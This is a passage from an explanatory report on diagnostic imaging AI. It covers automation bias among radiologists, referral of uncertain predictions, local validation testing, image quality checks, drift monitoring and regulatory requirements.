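Bernstein and colleagues also cite an earlier mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, which used older detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of the readers who used the software reported the cancer, compared with 46% of those who did not.

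In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

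| Experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Estimated share copied | Estimated accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the published figures. Suppose a reader copies a share d of the suggestions and judges the other mammograms with accuracy a:

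correct when the suggestion is right = d + (1 − d) × a

correct when the suggestion is wrong = (1 − d) × a

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves d. The calculation assumes that the two groups of mammograms were equally difficult. It also shows why the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm from a wrong suggestion: the 79.7% already includes help from correct suggestions. Without any suggestion, an inexperienced reader might have been correct only about half the time.

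Experience gave readers more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI, which marked some harmless features of blood vessels as aneurysms (bulges that can burst). With these false alarms, inexperienced readers gave "unremarkable" ratings 7 times out of 30, down from 19. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among the very experienced.

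Experts resist false alarms better than misses, perhaps because a false alarm directs them to a place they can examine and dismiss, whereas a missed lesion leaves them nothing to check. The mammography results fit this explanation. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that very experienced readers were much less likely than inexperienced ones to follow a suggestion that was too high. If this explanation is correct, experience will help least with a disease missing from the classifier's list, because the classifier will not point to it.

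AuntMinnie reports that Dratsch recommends showing users the AI's confidence. This would help with ordinary doubtful cases but not with confident errors on unfamiliar images. Simply warning radiologists to distrust the AI could instead lead to algorithm aversion, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes as rejecting information because it comes from a machine. A radiologist who records her own opinion before seeing the AI's would give the hospital two independent readings, although she could still change her mind afterwards.

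Vision-language models may make reviewers even more likely to defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured text conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

### When the model is rarely wrong

The invented AI answers were wrong on 13% of the chest X-rays and 30% of the later mammograms. A good program in a screening service would be wrong much less often, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. Radiologists who check such a program might therefore overlook a larger share of its errors.

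Suppose 100 of 10,000 screening images show cancer. A program flags 90 of those and 990 of the 9,900 normal images, then sorts the images into two lists.

| List | Images | Cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% |
| Not flagged | 8,920 | 10 | 0.1% |

Cancers are about one-ninth as common in the second list as in the original stream, and the program missed all of them. A radiologist reading this list would probably require more evidence before reporting a cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the same concern about the first list, where the higher share of cancers may lead radiologists to change their threshold without realising it.

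It is uncertain whether this happens, and by how much. None of the three experiments on wrong AI answers varied how often the AI erred. A direct test would show radiologists the same AI-missed cancers in two sessions, one in which the AI is often wrong and one in which it almost never is.

### Referral in practice

A radiologist cannot copy an answer that the model withholds, so referral removes automation bias on the images it catches. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, tested it on a network that looks for four chest conditions. The program refers a finding when the network's probability for it is close to 50%, where entropy is highest. These are some of the results:

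| Collection | Condition | Share referred | AUROC before | AUROC of remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PadChest | Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 15% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| NIH | Enlarged heart | 25% | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| NIH | Fluid around the lungs | 46% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| NIH | Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 43% | 73.3% | 68.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Consolidation | 2% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

AUROC rose in eight of the 12 combinations of collection and condition and fell in four. Three of the falls were on NIH images. Aperstein and colleagues attribute these to differences between the collections, although the network's earlier training had included NIH images.

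Removing uncertain answers can make the remaining ones worse. Suppose a network gives healthy patients a probability of 10%, the sick patients it detects 50%, and the sick patients it misses 5%. Referring every finding near 50% removes the sick patients whom the network ranked correctly, and the sick patients who remain all rank below the healthy ones. Something similar may have happened here, since few patients had consolidation or edema.

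The paper's summary is also more favourable than its figures. It reports that referral by entropy raised the average AUROC over the four conditions from 0.79 to 0.83, but the four published values average 0.80.

A later revision reports better results with a different measure, balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. According to ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), referring 30% of findings raised balanced accuracy on NIH images by 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the condition. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports gains of 0.07 to 0.09 for what appears to be the published version, and says they cut the balanced error by 25–36%. These figures suggest a balanced error of very roughly 20% among the answers the network still gave. The gains cover only those answers and don't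 show how well radiologists would have read the referred findings.

Referral helps much more on some tasks than on others. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, and 12 of those were wrong. The referrals were well targeted, but they missed 22 of the model's 34 errors.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested referral after a change in image resolution. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when the model classified only the quarter of images on which it was most confident and referred the rest. Even in that quarter, it detected only 61% of the abnormal images. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images more reliably.

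Referral can also select the wrong cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found that models combining several kinds of patient data were often uncertain when they were right and confident when they were wrong, particularly about conditions with few training examples. A hospital that referred such a model's uncertain cases to experts would send them many correct answers and leave errors on rarer conditions unreviewed.

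*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checks both the model's confidence about a chest X-ray and how well the image fits the training data. This could catch a confident answer about an unfamiliar image, if the second check recognises the image as unfamiliar.

Another arrangement lets the program clear normal images without an expert. A news report by ReachMD describes a Danish study in which a commercial tool's rates of critical misses on chest X-rays were equal to or lower than those of radiologists. Clearing normal images would save far more time than checking every answer, but if a cleared image showed a disease not on the tool's list, nobody would look at it. The hospital would therefore depend heavily on testing the tool with its own patients.

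### A local test before use

In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) built such a test for a group of community hospitals in Ontario. It contained 410 chest X-rays, about 1% of the site's yearly total. They chose 250 at random and added 160 likely to cause trouble, including poor-quality images, urgent findings, unusual findings and images with misleading cues.

They tested one company's product and three models trained on public data. Sensitivity was on average 20.7% below the developers' figures, and specificity 10.5% below. The shortfall in sensitivity was 43.4% on urgent findings and 45.9% on unusual findings, though the latter figure is based on only 20 images and has a confidence interval of 23.1% to 68.7%. A radiologist's review of the errors also found individual failures that could have harmed patients, such as missed air in the space between the lungs.

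The team found the difficult images partly through radiologists' reports, so a disease that the radiologists had overlooked was unlikely to be in the test. The test therefore cannot show whether the models would have caught such a disease.

The size of a local test depends on how small a loss the hospital wants to rule out. Sanayei and colleagues calculated how many images with disease a hospital needs to show that sensitivity is above a chosen minimum, with an 80% chance of success if the model performs as expected:

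| Expected sensitivity | To show more than 80% | To show more than 85% | To show more than 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94 | 304 | – |
| 95% | 37 | 68 | 203 |

Cutting the margin from ten points to five roughly triples the number of images needed. Rare diseases are the hardest to test. If a model detects all 20 examples of a disease, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that miss rate would detect all 20 about 5% of the time.

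In Moscow's 2020 trial of chest X-ray programs, described in *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis*, the organisers used two sets of 100 X-rays to check that programs met minimum requirements. Sets of that size can expose a program that fails badly at a new site, but they are too small to reveal a drop in performance of a few percentage points.

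### Automated checks on incoming images

A program can also check each image for technical faults before the classifier sees it. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, developed and tested such checks on 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. They designed the checks to clean up collections of training images, but many could also be used on new patients' images.

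The program identified only 34.0% of poor-quality images but correctly passed 96.7% of the others. Most of the poor-quality images it missed had scratches or missing pixels. When the researchers excluded images with those faults, it identified all the remaining poor-quality images, including blurred and low-contrast ones.

Hospitals can't rely on the information stored with an image either. Selby and colleagues examined a field that stated the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of files. In 2.9% of the files that did state it, the field would have led a program to treat a side view as a frontal one. A classifier built for frontal views would then receive side views without warning.

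Their program can also remove printed text, which classifiers commonly use as a shortcut. It removed all the text and markings from 88.5% of images, and another 8.9% had none. The researchers then trained networks to recognise frontal views. A network trained on the original images did significantly worse on images with the text removed, while networks trained on images without text did well with or without it. Removing text from incoming images could therefore make an existing classifier less accurate if it had learned to rely on the text, so a hospital should test the program and classifier together.

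The full set of checks took about 17 seconds per image on a computer with 100 processors. That is fast enough to clean an image collection overnight, but a busy emergency department would probably need a faster version.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the images, or in what they mean, after a model enters use. The usual check compares recent images with a fixed set from when the model worked well. If they are compared only with last week's images, a slowly dimming factory lamp may never trigger an alarm, because each week looks much like the one before.

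Suppose an OOD detector normally flags 5% of a hospital's images. In a week with n images, the hospital can calculate

z = (number flagged − 0.05n)/√(n × 0.05 × 0.95)

and investigate if z exceeds 3, which should rarely happen by chance. With 1,000 images, the expected number is 50 and the alarm sounds at 71. If a new scanner supplies 100 of the images and the detector flags 60% of them, the total rises to about 105 and the hospital notices in the first week.

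This kind of monitoring detects new equipment well but rare diseases poorly. Suppose a new disease appears in five of the 1,000 images, and the detector again flags 60% of them. The expected total rises only from 50 to about 53. Even if the hospital added up its counts from week to week, the expected total would take about 57 weeks to cross the alarm level.

Tracking more features of the images increases the chance of noticing a change but creates more false alarms. A hospital that tracks 50 measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, should expect about one false alarm every two weeks.

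Accuracy can also fall when the overall mix of images stays the same. Suppose a pneumonia classifier has learned to treat images from machine A, used on the wards, as more likely to show pneumonia than images from machine B, used in the emergency department. The two departments take equal numbers of X-rays, and then they swap machines. The number of images from each machine and the number of patients with pneumonia stay the same, so a monitor that tracks these totals detects no change. But the classifier now treats emergency patients as more likely to have pneumonia than ward patients, when the reverse is true.

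A new scanner may also set off the alarm even though the classifier reads its images well, as the fetal ultrasound experiments suggest. An alarm about the images is therefore a reason to test accuracy, but accuracy can fall without one.

Measuring a classifier's accuracy directly requires correct diagnoses, which arrive slowly. To confirm that a classifier's sensitivity, expected to be 90%, is still above 80%, a hospital needs 94 patients with the disease. If one patient in 100 has it, finding them takes about 9,400 images.

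Automation bias can also corrupt the diagnoses used for monitoring. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and the classifier detects 80. A radiologist who accepts its answer half the time, and otherwise detects 80% of cases, will confirm 72 of those 80 and find 8 of the 20 that the classifier missed. The hospital's records will show 80 patients with the disease, of whom the classifier detected 72, so the classifier's sensitivity will appear to be 90% when it is really 80%. To avoid this, the hospital could ask radiologists to read a random sample of images without seeing the classifier's answer, or wait for biopsies and later scans.

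### What regulators ask for

Official approval doesn't remove the need for these checks. Sanayei and colleagues note that approval generally implies that a product works under ideal conditions, which may differ from those at a particular hospital. They add that some jurisdictions exempt certain predictive software from review. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration encouraged manufacturers to plan how to monitor an AI device's performance after sale.

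The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk. Its rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, require providers to monitor performance after sale and to design the systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. That awareness may not be enough, since the radiologists in Bernstein's study knew that the programs were imperfect and still followed many wrong answers.

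Animal patients have less protection. Burti, Zotti and Banzato (2024), in *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, point out that no agency approves veterinary AI tools, so nobody certifies the sellers' claims about accuracy. General practitioners rather than radiologists read most veterinary X-rays. If they resemble the inexperienced readers in the mammography study, they will often follow the program when it is wrong.
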